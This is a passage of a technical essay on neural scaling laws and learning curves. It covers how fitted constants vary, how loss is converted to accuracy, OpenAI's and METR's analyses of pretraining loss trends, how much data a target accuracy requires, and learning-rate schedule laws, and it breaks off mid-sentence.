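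The exponents of the two laws look far apart because Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss without subtracting a floor. At Chinchilla's scale, the excess above the floor is only 13% of the whole loss, so quadrupling the compute removes 19% of the excess but only 2.4% of the whole loss. A slope measured on the whole loss therefore looks much flatter than one measured on the excess.

### How much depends on the fitting

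The floor is also hard to measure. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) extracted 245 data points from a figure in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, refitted the same formula and could not recover the published constants. Their fit has a floor of about 1.82 and a data exponent of about 0.37. For Chinchilla, the two sets of constants give losses within 2% of each other. But the loss above the floor, which further training could remove, is about 0.25 with the published constants and about a third lower, at 0.16, with the refitted ones.

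Li and colleagues tested how such choices change a law, using Besiroglu and colleagues' points, a second team's models and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Training every model at a single learning rate (the step size of gradient descent), instead of tuning it for each, greatly changed the fitted law. Leaving out the largest models shifted the recommended balance of data and parameters. When they kept only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fit recommended fewer than 18 at large budgets, and when they kept only models with at least 22, it recommended more than 22.

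Fitting five constants at once is difficult because a search can give different answers from different starting points. On the points taken from Hoffmann and colleagues' figure, a search that began at the published constants returned almost exactly the published law, but a search from 4,500 starting points found a closer fit with different constants.

Li and colleagues also tried Kaplan and colleagues' formula, but its predicted optimum was repeatedly a single training token. This may be partly due to an error, since they print the formula with both fractions inverted. When a formula of that form is fitted to a loss that falls with scale, its predicted loss is always lowest when the whole budget goes into either parameters or data.

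Only 28 of the 51 papers in the survey describe how they fitted their curves, and only 19 provide analysis code. This is a serious problem for estimating the best ratio of tokens to parameters. It matters less for the shape of the curve, because every version of these laws has diminishing returns, whatever the fitted constants. For the same reason, none of these refits tests concavity.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2022) allowed more freedom in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*. They argued that researchers should judge a formula by how well it predicts larger scales, and compared the power law, with and without a floor, with richer forms. The richest relates the error $\varepsilon$ to the training effort $x$ by

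$$\frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\infty}{(\varepsilon_0-\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}=\beta x^{-c}$$

where $\varepsilon_\infty$ is the floor and $\varepsilon_0$ is the error of random guessing. With $\alpha=0$ this is the ordinary power law with a floor. With $\alpha=1$ it is exactly MMF4, the log-sigmoid curve that did well on the Learning Curve Database. The formula therefore allows an early stretch of rising returns. The team's method extrapolated more accurately than earlier ones on image classification, translation and language modelling, and on tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The small-scale comparisons and this large-scale one therefore agree that a fourth constant helps.

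### From loss to accuracy

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws describe loss, but people who use a model usually care whether its answers are right. The link between the two is simplest for exact answers. If a model samples each token from its own probabilities, its chance of producing a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of that answer's tokens. The total log loss on the answer, $S$, is minus the logarithm of that product, so the chance is $e^{-S}$.

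Suppose $S$ has no floor and falls as a power law, $S=Gn^{-c}$, with exponent 0.1:

| Training effort | Loss on the whole answer | Chance of the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1 thousand | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 million | 2 | 13.5% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 36.8% |
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 60.7% |

Each thousandfold increase in effort removes half as much loss as the one before, yet the gains in accuracy grow from about 2 points to 12, 23 and 24. On a log axis, the accuracy curve is S-shaped and steepest where the loss $S$ is 1 and accuracy is 37%. On a linear axis, the curve gets steeper only while $S$ is above $(1+c)/c$, where $c$ is the exponent. For an exponent of 0.1, that limit is a loss of 11, where accuracy is below 0.002%, too low to notice. For an exponent of 1, the limit is a loss of 2, so the curve gets steeper until accuracy reaches 13.5%.

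The logarithm of accuracy in this example is itself a power law, the form that *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fits to benchmark scores. Real benchmarks are more complicated than this example, because many accept more than one wording of the answer, and a multiple-choice score starts at chance and depends only on which option gets the highest probability.

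Developers therefore usually measure the link between loss and accuracy instead of deriving it. Dubey and colleagues (2024), who trained Meta's Llama 3 models, predicted a model's loss on a benchmark's correct answers from its training compute, then converted that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to existing models. On a set of school science questions, the forecast for their largest model was only slightly too low.

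The choice of score can change the apparent shape of the curve. In an example cited by Li and colleagues, Wei and colleagues reported abilities that appeared suddenly in large models, but Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth improvement when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. Loss also cannot always substitute for a measure of skill. Neumann and Gros, who trained programs to play board games, could fit a power law to playing strength but not to test loss.

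### The loss of OpenAI's models since 2022

OpenAI published a record of this loss for its own models in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity, or equivalently cross-entropy loss, as a shared measure of progress. Log-perplexity is the log loss described earlier, averaged over tokens, so when it falls by 0.1, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens rises by about 10%.

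The record covers 13 base models, which have been pretrained to predict text but not trained further. OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and later OpenAI models have scored below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

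Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On the first line, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. On the second, which starts in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

Some of the contrast may come from the measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reports a concern that the figures do not correct for the change of tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer makes longer tokens, and the same text cut into 10% fewer tokens has an 11% higher average loss per token. An uncorrected change would hide some of the progress around 2024 and exaggerate the ratio of 7.1, but it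 could not explain the fall in 2026, because the tokenizer changed much earlier. The blog also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact in the graph's shape, and that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

Capability has recently improved without a matching fall in pretraining loss. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The products improved a great deal, mostly through later training stages and through models that reason at length before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

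Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, published the company's loss curve in December 2026, and it also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much of the improvement in benchmark scores is not explained by loss. It covers reasoning models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, and scores them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, the index still rose over time at 52% of the rate for the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Measuring perplexity on code, web text or other data made little difference.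 Any formula that converts loss to accuracy therefore goes out of date quickly, even if it was accurate for the models it was fitted to.

Capability indices and loss also bend at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared at least eight trend shapes for capability against calendar time, and found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models. The one exception was an index based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code without tools. That index followed a single straight line. The break in OpenAI's loss came later, and capability indices show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports three METR researchers' hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a benchmark that allows long answers would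 measure something that the loss does not.

### Movement along the curve and movement of the curve

OpenAI's graph plots models by date, and the models differ in size, data and training method. It is therefore not a learning curve, which shows how performance changes with training effort when the method is held fixed. The best loss of each year can fall faster and faster even while each method has diminishing returns.

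To separate the two, suppose a better method works like a multiplier on compute. With compute $R$, an efficiency $h$ for the current methods and an exponent $a$, the loss is

$$L=L_\infty+A\,(hR)^{-a}$$

More compute moves a model along its curve, while a higher $h$ shifts the whole curve so the same compute gives a lower loss. Each year, the loss falls by about $a$ times the remaining excess loss times the growth rate of effective compute, $hR$. If effective compute grows by a constant factor every year, the excess loss also shrinks by a constant factor, so the yearly fall gets smaller. The fall can speed up only if effective compute grows faster, or if the exponent or the floor changes.

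The table shows a hypothetical developer with an exponent of 0.15. For the first two years, its compute grows 1.5-fold a year and its methods do not improve. After that, its compute grows threefold and its efficiency fourfold each year.

| Year | Compute | Efficiency of methods | Excess loss with the year-0 method | Actual excess loss | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | – |
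| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 4 | 0.300 | 0.244 | 0.110 |
| 4 | 20.25 | 16 | 0.255 | 0.168 | 0.076 |

The yearly fall in loss grows fivefold in year 3. Yet with the year-0 method, each unit of compute lowers the loss by less every year, by 0.047 in the first year, then 0.030, 0.012 and 0.003. Even that method's loss falls faster in year 3 than in year 2, because the developer buys so much more compute. Loss falls more slowly in year 4, although compute and efficiency keep growing at the same rates, because less excess loss remains.

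Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given performance about every 8 months. That makes $h$ grow about 2.8-fold a year, but the 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months. The paper attributes more of the total progress to growing compute than to better methods.

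A better method can also make the curve steeper. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes methods that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In an example with made-up numbers, one method is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.1 at $10^{20}$ operations and by 4 at $10^{25}$. Its advantage grows roughly as compute to the power 0.11. This would raise a learning-curve exponent of 0.15 to about 0.167, so the curve would still be concave.

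The same formula gives a rough idea of how large the change at OpenAI was. If the loss on OpenAI's code had about 0.4 left to fall when the break came, and the exponent was 0.15, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' law, then a fall of 0.022 a year corresponds to effective compute growing 1.4-fold a year, and a fall of 0.156 a year to growth of about 13-fold. Nobody knows the floor for this data, and the exponent comes from other text, so only the contrast between the two growth rates is informative. Growth of 1.4-fold is less than Ho and colleagues' estimate for better methods alone.

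That slow start fits an explanation from gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then within a few months fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used its spare compute. If so, the steep line comes from clearing a backlog, and the slope should ease once the backlog is gone. Pachocki expects the opposite and thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. A few months of models after the break are not enough to distinguish a one-off catch-up from a lasting change of pace.

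Evidence from other developers suggests that movement along the curve matters more. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training compute explains 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier. However, their regressions control for release date, which removes any improvement that all developers made at the same time. Their result therefore helps explain why one leading model beats another of the same age, but has little bearing on why the whole field speeds up.

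Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lie on the line through the earlier ones, the improvement came from more compute alone. If they lie below it, better methods or better data moved the curve. Training models of several sizes with the same 2026 method would show whether the curve also became steeper.

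## How far beyond its data can a fitted curve be trusted?

A team that pays for its data usually wants to know how many examples it needs to reach a given accuracy. For the model with 70% accuracy at 1,000 examples and 80% at 4,000, again assuming a ceiling of 90%, reaching 89% takes about 14,000 examples under the logarithmic or exponential model and 400,000 under the power law. Yet all three curves pass through both measurements and stay within 2 points of one another in between.

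In published tests, fitted curves mostly predict accuracy to within a few points at two to four times the largest measured training size, but at ten times that size they can be wrong by 20 points or more. Estimating how much data a target accuracy requires is harder than predicting accuracy at a given size, because returns diminish. At 400,000 examples, the power law predicts a gain of about 1.25 points per million further examples, so an error of a tenth of a point in the predicted accuracy changes the estimated requirement by about 80,000 examples.

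### Least squares, step by step

To fit the saturating power law to accuracies $y_i$ measured at training sizes $n_i$, least squares looks for the constants that minimise

$$S(A,b,c)=\sum_i w_i\left(y_i-A+b\,n_i^{-c}\right)^2$$

The weights $w_i$ set how much each measurement counts. Because $c$ is an exponent, no formula gives the minimum directly, and software has to search for it. The usual method, Levenberg–Marquardt, works like this:

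1. Start from a guess, such as $A=0.95$, $b=0.5$ and $c=1$.
2. Compute the residuals, which are the gaps between measured and predicted accuracy.
3. Work out how much each prediction changes with a small change in each constant. The rate is 1 for $A$, $-n^{-c}$ for $b$ and $b\,n^{-c}\ln n$ for $c$.
4. Treat these rates as fixed. The problem is then an ordinary linear regression, which gives the changes in $A$, $b$ and $c$ that should shrink the residuals most.
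5. Keep the changes if they lower $S$, and otherwise try smaller ones. Repeat from step 2 until $S$ hardly falls.

The result of a fit can depend on the starting guess, as it did for Hoffmann and colleagues' law. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that when several sets of constants fit equally well, the search method determines which set is found. Searching over a grid of exponents removes part of the problem, because for any fixed exponent the power law is linear in $A$ and $b$, so a regression finds their best values exactly. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, do this for exponents from 0.01 to 0.99 and keep the best, with a small penalty for differing from 0.5, the value classical theory suggests.

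### Logarithms and weights

Many researchers fit a straight line to the logarithms of the errors rather than a curve to the errors themselves, which is easier but gives a different answer. Suppose error is 40% at 100 examples, 22% at 1,000 and 18% at 10,000, and we fit a power law with no floor. Least squares on the errors gives an exponent of 0.20 and predicts 10% error at about 100,000 examples. Least squares on their logarithms gives an exponent of 0.17 and predicts 10% error at about 200,000. The second curve is flatter because the low error at 10,000 examples counts for more when the fit uses logarithms.

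Neither method is always right. Viering and Loog question the usual assumption that noise is bell-shaped in the original units, since a loss is normally never negative, and they advise caution with any confidence interval based on that assumption. The scaling-law papers that Li and colleagues surveyed use squared error on the loss, squared error on its logarithm, and the Huber loss. The Huber loss squares small misses but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so one bad run has less influence.

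Weights matter when fitting the curve because small training sets give noisier results. Hoiem and colleagues model the variance of a measured error at size $n$ as $\sigma_0^2+\hat\sigma^2/n$. The first term comes from random starting values and training, and does not shrink with more data. The second comes from which training examples happen to be drawn. They divide each measurement's weight by this variance, and also by the number of models trained at that size. Otherwise their 16 models at 25 images per class would outweigh the single model at 400.

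To test the weights, they fitted curves for 16 image classifiers on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), left out one training size at a time, and predicted the error there:

| Fit | Average miss, in points | Miss at the largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by variance and number of models | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| Weighted by variance only | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Unweighted | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| Weighted by both, exponent fixed at 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.21 |
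| Weighted by both, with a fourth constant | 1.30 | 1.00 |

The four-constant formula fitted the measurements slightly better than the three-constant one but predicted worse, which suggests that it was fitting noise. The prediction errors are small, but the left-out size was always within a factor of two of the nearest size in the fit.

### Why the ceiling and the exponent trade off

A power law's ceiling depends on how fast the accuracy gains shrink with each doubling of training effort. When they barely shrink, a tiny change in the ratio between successive gains changes the ceiling a lot.

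Suppose the team adds a measurement at 2,000 examples and no longer assumes a ceiling. The earlier power law predicts 75.86% at that point. The table shows what happens if the measurement is half a point below or above that prediction, while the measurements at either end stay at 70% and 80%.

| Accuracy at 2,000 | Exponent | Ceiling | Predicted at 8,000 | Predicted at 64,000 | Examples needed for 89% |
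|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.36% | 0.21 | 110% | 84.0% | 93.1% | 22,000 |
| 75.86% | 0.50 | 90% | 82.9% | 87.5% | 400,000 |
| 76.36% | 0.80 | 85% | 82.1% | 84.4% | Never reached |

Half a point is an ordinary amount of noise. The forecasts for 8,000 examples still agree to within 2 points, but the estimated data requirement ranges from 22,000 examples to infinity. Capping the accuracy ceiling at 100% rules out the first row but still allows any ceiling from 85% to 100%. In reinforcement learning, a power-law fit to early measurements also gave a misleading forecast of the ceiling.

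Hoiem and colleagues found the same trade-off between exponent and error floor in real networks. For a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, a fit with the exponent left free gave an exponent of 0.35 and an impossible error floor of −2.2%. Fixing the exponent at 0.5 and using only the three largest sizes raised the floor to 9.2%. Both fits gave an error of about 27.7% at 400 images per class. When the team refitted one curve 100 times to four resampled measurements, the error at the largest size stayed stable, but the predicted floor varied widely.

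They therefore recommend reporting the error $e_N$ at the full dataset size $N$ and a slope, the data-reliance $\beta_N$, which equals $2c$ times the excess error at $N$. The error with $d$ times as much data is then roughly

$$e(dN)\approx e_N+\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}-1\right)\beta_N$$

In the running example, the error at 4,000 examples is 20% and $\beta_N$ is 10 points, so training on four times as much data lowers the error by about 5 points. Hoiem and colleagues treat four times the data as the limit of accurate extrapolation for their curves.

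Even when the floor is known, a forecast becomes less certain with distance from the measured range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that an uncertain exponent widens the forecast's margin of error in proportion to the logarithm of that distance. If the excess error is measured to within 5% at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, a straight-line fit on log-log axes predicts it to within about 8% at 8,000 examples and 27% at 400,000. These margins are small compared with the uncertainty from an unknown ceiling or the wrong formula.

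### Estimating how much data a target needs

Lucas and colleagues simulated collecting data to reach a target score. For each of seven computer-vision tasks, including image classification, object detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel), they trained models on growing shares of a dataset and joined the scores with straight lines to serve as the true curve. Each simulation started with only the first 10% of the data (20% for one dataset). They fitted a formula to the scores from at most ten small subsets, added as many examples as it estimated the target required, and refitted if the model fell short, with a limit of one, three or five rounds.

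They compared the power law, the logarithm, an arctangent and an "algebraic root", another curve that levels off. Predicting the score on larger datasets, the formulas missed by these typical amounts, in points of accuracy:

| Dataset and share used for fitting | Power law | Logarithm | Algebraic root | Arctangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 39.0 | 32.3 | 33.6 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet, 10% | 23.9 | 17.2 | 60.1 | 3.2 |
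| ImageNet, 50% | 5.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The arctangent predicted accuracy best on all the classification datasets but gave the worst estimates of how much data to collect. Reaching 67% on ImageNet took about 900,000 images. Starting from 10% of the data, using the arctangent led to collecting about 4.5 million in the first round, because the curve flattens early and a slightly low accuracy forecast near the target greatly increases the estimated number of images. On one segmentation task, it led to collecting more than ten times the necessary data. The other three formulas usually underestimated the data needed. With a single round of collection on ImageNet, using the power law led to collecting as little as 43% of the data needed for some targets. Fits to 600,000 ImageNet images had accuracy errors of 1 to 6 points, but their estimates of the data needed were still off by 120,000 to 310,000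 images.

Underestimates are easier to fix, since the team can collect more data. With five rounds of collection, every formula reached at least 90% of the required data on all datasets except CIFAR-10. Lucas and colleagues also corrected for underestimates by aiming for a score a few points above the real target. They chose the smallest margin that met every target on CIFAR-10 and reused it on the other datasets. With this margin and five rounds, using the power law, the logarithm or the algebraic root led to collecting between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum data needed.

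Without the extra rounds, adding the margin can greatly overestimate the data needed. On a segmentation task with a single round, the power law's worst case was 58% of the required data without the margin and about 25 times the requirement with it.

These formulas treat all examples as interchangeable. *How much data do you need?* (2024) replaces the total number of examples with a weighted sum of the numbers in each class, which can help identify the class worth collecting. This adds constants to fit, so the paper uses a selection step to drop those that do not help prediction.

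### Forecasts from a handful of examples

With only a few examples per class, a fitted power law often overestimates the data needed to reach a given accuracy. In *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues adapted pretrained networks to 16 classification and 10 detection datasets, and typically fitted curves to results from one to five images per class. On log-log axes, the error fell slowly at first, then faster and along a straight line. A power law fitted to the slow part extends that slow decline, and in several cases it overestimated the data needed by more than a thousandfold.

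Their piecewise power law allows for the bend. With accuracy $v$,

$$\ln(1-v)=\begin{cases}\theta_1+\theta_2\ln n+\theta_3(\ln n)^2 & n\le N\\ \theta_4+\theta_5\ln n & n>N\end{cases}$$

The two pieces must join smoothly, which leaves four constants to find. A handful of data points is too few to locate the switch $N$, so a separate model, trained on learning curves from other datasets, predicts it. The average error in predicted accuracy fell from 9.2 to 5.8 points on classification and from 3.6 to 2.4 on detection.

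For data requirements, Jain and colleagues added a cap on each round of collection. The team collects only as far as the point where three standard deviations of the forecast reach 5 points of accuracy, then refits. They report that this cuts the overestimation of data by 76% on classification and 91% on detection. Their results support both figures, with qualifications:

- The averages leave out datasets on which the power law overestimated by ten times or more. That exclusion works against the new method, which did well on most of them.
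- A single dataset, Stanford Cars, supplies about two thirds of the power law's total error on the 11 remaining classification datasets. Without it, the cut is about a quarter.
- On those 11 datasets the piecewise formula without the cap was far worse than the plain power law. It overestimated by about 90 times on pictures of diseased cassava plants, for example. The cap therefore accounts for the whole classification gain, and the main comparison has no power law with the same cap. On detection the formula helps by itself.

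Jain and colleagues' success is thus partly a result about caution: collecting in limited steps prevents the most expensive mistakes.

### Planning medical studies

Labelling medical data takes experts' time, and rare diseases provide few cases to label. In *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on top of four pretrained image models to detect 21 findings in chest X-rays. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They then fitted a power law to results from up to 50 positive cases to forecast how many a classifier would need to reach an AUC of 0.90.

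For ResNet-50, the one model not pretrained on medical images, the fitted curve needed more than a million cases to reach an AUC of 0.90 on 14 of the 21 findings, and on two more it never reached 0.90. Forecasts that large show little more than that this model is unlikely to reach the target in practice. The fit also restricted the ceiling to between 0.8 and 1.0, so even a classifier barely better than chance got a ceiling of at least 0.8. For XraySigLIP, the strongest of the four models, forecasts were often below 100 cases. But on collapsed lung tissue the forecast was 67 cases, while the measured AUC on all the available training data was only 0.81.

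Nechaev and colleagues found that the error in predicting final AUC fell quickly until the fit included about 50 to 100 positive cases, then changed little. They also found that the early slope correlated with the final AUC. Neither result measures the accuracy of forecasts of the number of cases needed, which are far more sensitive.

Other medical studies avoid extrapolation by measuring performance up to the sample size they need. *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data* drew ten random subsets at each size, usually from 500 to 50,000 patients, and averaged the results. A malaria tutorial, *How to use learning curves to evaluate the sample size*, gives 835 patients, the largest training set it tried, as the minimum for predicting slow-clearing infections with a balanced error rate (the average of the error rates in the two classes) of 16.6%.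 The error ranged from 12.4% to 22.7%.

That range matters to anyone who will collect data only once. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two criteria for choosing a sample size. The mean criterion requires the average model at a given size to meet the target, while the assurance criterion requires most models, say 80%, to meet it. The paper's software simulates datasets, fits a learning curve and searches for the smallest size that meets either criterion, although its answer depends on how closely the simulated data resemble real data.

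Meeting the assurance criterion takes much more data near a ceiling. In the running example, suppose accuracy varies between training sets with a standard deviation of half a point. For accuracy to reach 89% four times out of five, the average has to be about 89.4%. Under the power law, that takes 1.2 million examples instead of 400,000.

### Testing a forecast before paying for it

A team can check a forecast on the data it already has:

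1. Train at four or more sizes, each double the last, with repeated runs at the small ones. Look for peaks and dips before fitting. Yan and colleagues found that the squared error of a fitted POW4 was typically more than ten times larger on curves that were not monotone or not convex, even at the points used for the fit.
2. Set aside the largest size or two, and fit several formulas to the rest. The power law predicted best on average when Brumen and colleagues fitted half of each curve, but an average lead is no guarantee for one dataset. The held-out sizes must stay out of the fit. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026), a study of motion-sensor data, fits a logarithm to all ten of its sizes and warns that the full-data point is therefore no independent check.
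3. Drop any formula that misses the held-out results by clearly more than the noise, and refit the others to all the data.
4. Report the smallest and largest requirement among the surviving formulas. With eight formulas and one round, Lucas and colleagues found that this range contained the true requirement more than 80% of the time for image classification. It can be very wide: for 3-D object detection it ran on average from about half the true requirement to 27 times or more.
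5. Collect part of the data, then refit.

Resampling the measurements gives an interval for each constant but does not test the choice of formula. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refits its power law to 1,000 resampled sets of measurements. It also tests the method on artificial data and recovers the true exponent to within 0.015. The artificial data follow a power law, so this test cannot show whether real training follows one.

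In the running example, all three formulas predict that reaching 89% will take about 14,000 examples or more, so the team can safely double its data to 8,000 before choosing a formula. At 8,000, the power law predicts 82.9%, the logarithm 85.0% and the exponential 86.0%, and a test set of 10,000 items is enough to tell the power law from the other two. If the model scores 86%, another 6,000 examples should be enough to reach the target. If it scores 83%, the target either requires far more data or is out of reach.

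## Which curves describe accuracy within a single training run?

Forecasting accuracy within a training run can help a team decide, for example, whether to pay for another 250 epochs after the first 30. The best-supported formula is a power law with a ceiling, but only while the learning rate stays constant or changes gently and the model does not overfit. A sudden cut in the learning rate can make accuracy jump, and overfitting makes it fall, and power-law, exponential and logarithmic curves cannot reproduce either change.

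### One model, measured many times

Within a single run, the model at epoch 20 is the model at epoch 19 with some further updates, unlike the separate models behind a dataset-size curve, so an unlucky start or a few bad updates affect later points. All the points in a run are also measured on the same test cases. With 10,000 validation images, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, and most of that error is the same at epochs 19 and 20, so it moves the whole curve up or down instead of scattering the points. A formula can therefore fit hundreds of points closely and still be off by about 0.4 percentage points on new cases.

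The unit on the horizontal axis also matters. Viering and Loog warn that the number of steps can depend on the size of the dataset and the batch (the group of examples used for each update). With 40,000 training images, an epoch takes 4,000 steps in batches of 10 but 40 in batches of 1,000.

The loss partway through a run also depends on the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds. Language models are most often trained with the cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along half a cosine wave, typically to a tenth of its peak. Halfway through a 20,000-step run, the rate is still just over half its peak, so the loss tends to be higher than at the end of a run planned for 10,000 steps. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to completed cosine runs. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*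 (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a law mispredicts the loss partway through a run.

### What a cut in the learning rate does

Cutting the learning rate lowers the loss quickly, because the noise that keeps the loss up is roughly proportional to the rate. To measure the effect, Luo and colleagues trained a language model at a rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ for 8,000 steps, dropped the rate abruptly to $9\times10^{-5}$, and compared the loss with that of a run that kept the higher rate. They matched the two runs by the sum of their learning rates over all steps, since runs with the same sum have similar losses. By this measure, 3,000 steps after the drop correspond to 900 steps at the old rate.

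They fitted the extra fall in loss with a power form, $0.13\,(1-(1+0.21x)^{-0.15})$, and with an exponential, $0.079\,(1-e^{-0.01x})$, where $x$ is the number of steps since the drop. (They print the power form without the minus sign in its exponent.)

| Steps after the drop | Extra fall in loss, power form | Extra fall in loss, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
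| 300 | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 0.072 | 0.079 |
| 3,000 | 0.081 | 0.079 |

The power form fit the measurements better than the exponential, because the gain keeps growing slowly long after the exponential levels off. Half of the gain reached by step 3,000 arrives within about the first 50 steps, which looks like a vertical drop on a plot of the whole run.

The gain per step rises sharply at the cut, to about 0.004 in the fitted curve. A run with one unit of excess loss at step 8,000, falling as a power law with exponent 0.5, gains only 0.00006 per step. The loss curve is therefore not convex at the cut, even if it is convex before and after it.

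### Predicting the loss under any schedule

Luo and colleagues generalise this result to a formula they call the multi-power law. Let $\eta_k$ be the learning rate at step $k$ and $S_k(t)$ the sum of the rates from step $k$ to step $t$. The loss after $t$ steps is

$$L(t)=L_0+A\,(S_W+S_1(t))^{-\alpha}-B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\left[1-\left(1+C\eta_k^{-\gamma}S_k(t)\right)^{-\beta}\right]$$

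Here $S_W$ is the sum of the learning rates during warm-up, a short opening phase in which the rate climbs to its peak. The first two terms are a power law with a floor, with effort measured by the sum of the learning rates instead of the number of steps. The last term adds a gain for each cut in the learning rate, which is proportional to the size of the cut and grows towards a limit.

In a cosine run, the last tenth of the steps supplies only about 2% of the learning rate summed over the run, so the formula's first two terms alone would make the curve nearly flat there. The loss keeps falling because lowering the learning rate still reduces it. Raising the rate has the opposite effect, so the loss can rise in the middle of a run without any overfitting. Luo and colleagues derived the formula for falling rates, but it also predicted the loss in runs whose learning rate rose and fell repeatedly.

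A power-form law with seven constants was fitted to three runs: a 24,000-step run with a constant learning rate, a 24,000-step run with a cosine schedule, and a 16,000-step run with one drop in the learning rate. The fitted law then predicted the loss in runs with other schedules, and in runs of 72,000 steps, for models of 25, 100 and 400 million parameters. Its average error was between 0.004 and 0.005. A rival law from Tissue and colleagues, which implies an exponential gain after a cut in the learning rate, had errors between 0.005 and 0.007. The power form had the lower error at every model size, but the margin was small, and repeat runs with different random seeds varied by about 0.001.

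The formula is accurate enough to use for designing learning-rate schedules. Luo and colleagues searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss and found one that holds the learning rate at its peak and then lowers it almost to zero. Its actual final loss was more than 0.02 below that of the cosine schedule. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.2 points on five of six benchmarks and was practically unchanged on the sixth.

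They also prove that a law of nearly this form holds for a simplified loss surface if the curvatures and the noise follow power laws. This extends the earlier argument that a mixture of exponentials can add up to a power law.

The fit is slightly worse at higher peak learning rates, and small deviations appear in very long runs. The law also covers only training in which the model never sees the same text twice, and so has no chance to overfit.

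### When accuracy turns down

Most smaller models see their examples many times, and their validation accuracy can fall late in a run. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), training loss fell from 1.81 to 0.16 over nine epochs, while validation loss reached its lowest range around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.13. Validation accuracy fell from 74.77% at epoch 6 to 73.60% at epoch 9.

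By the end, the geometric mean probability that the network gave the correct class was 85% on the training images and 32% on the validation images. The loss changed more than the accuracy because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A single run that lost 1.2 points is weak evidence about the exact size of the effect, but such declines are familiar.

### Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter's method

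The most influential attempt to forecast training-run curves came from the search for good hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. A search program may train hundreds of networks, and many of them are visibly poor after a few epochs. Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015), in *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, built a rule that stops such runs:

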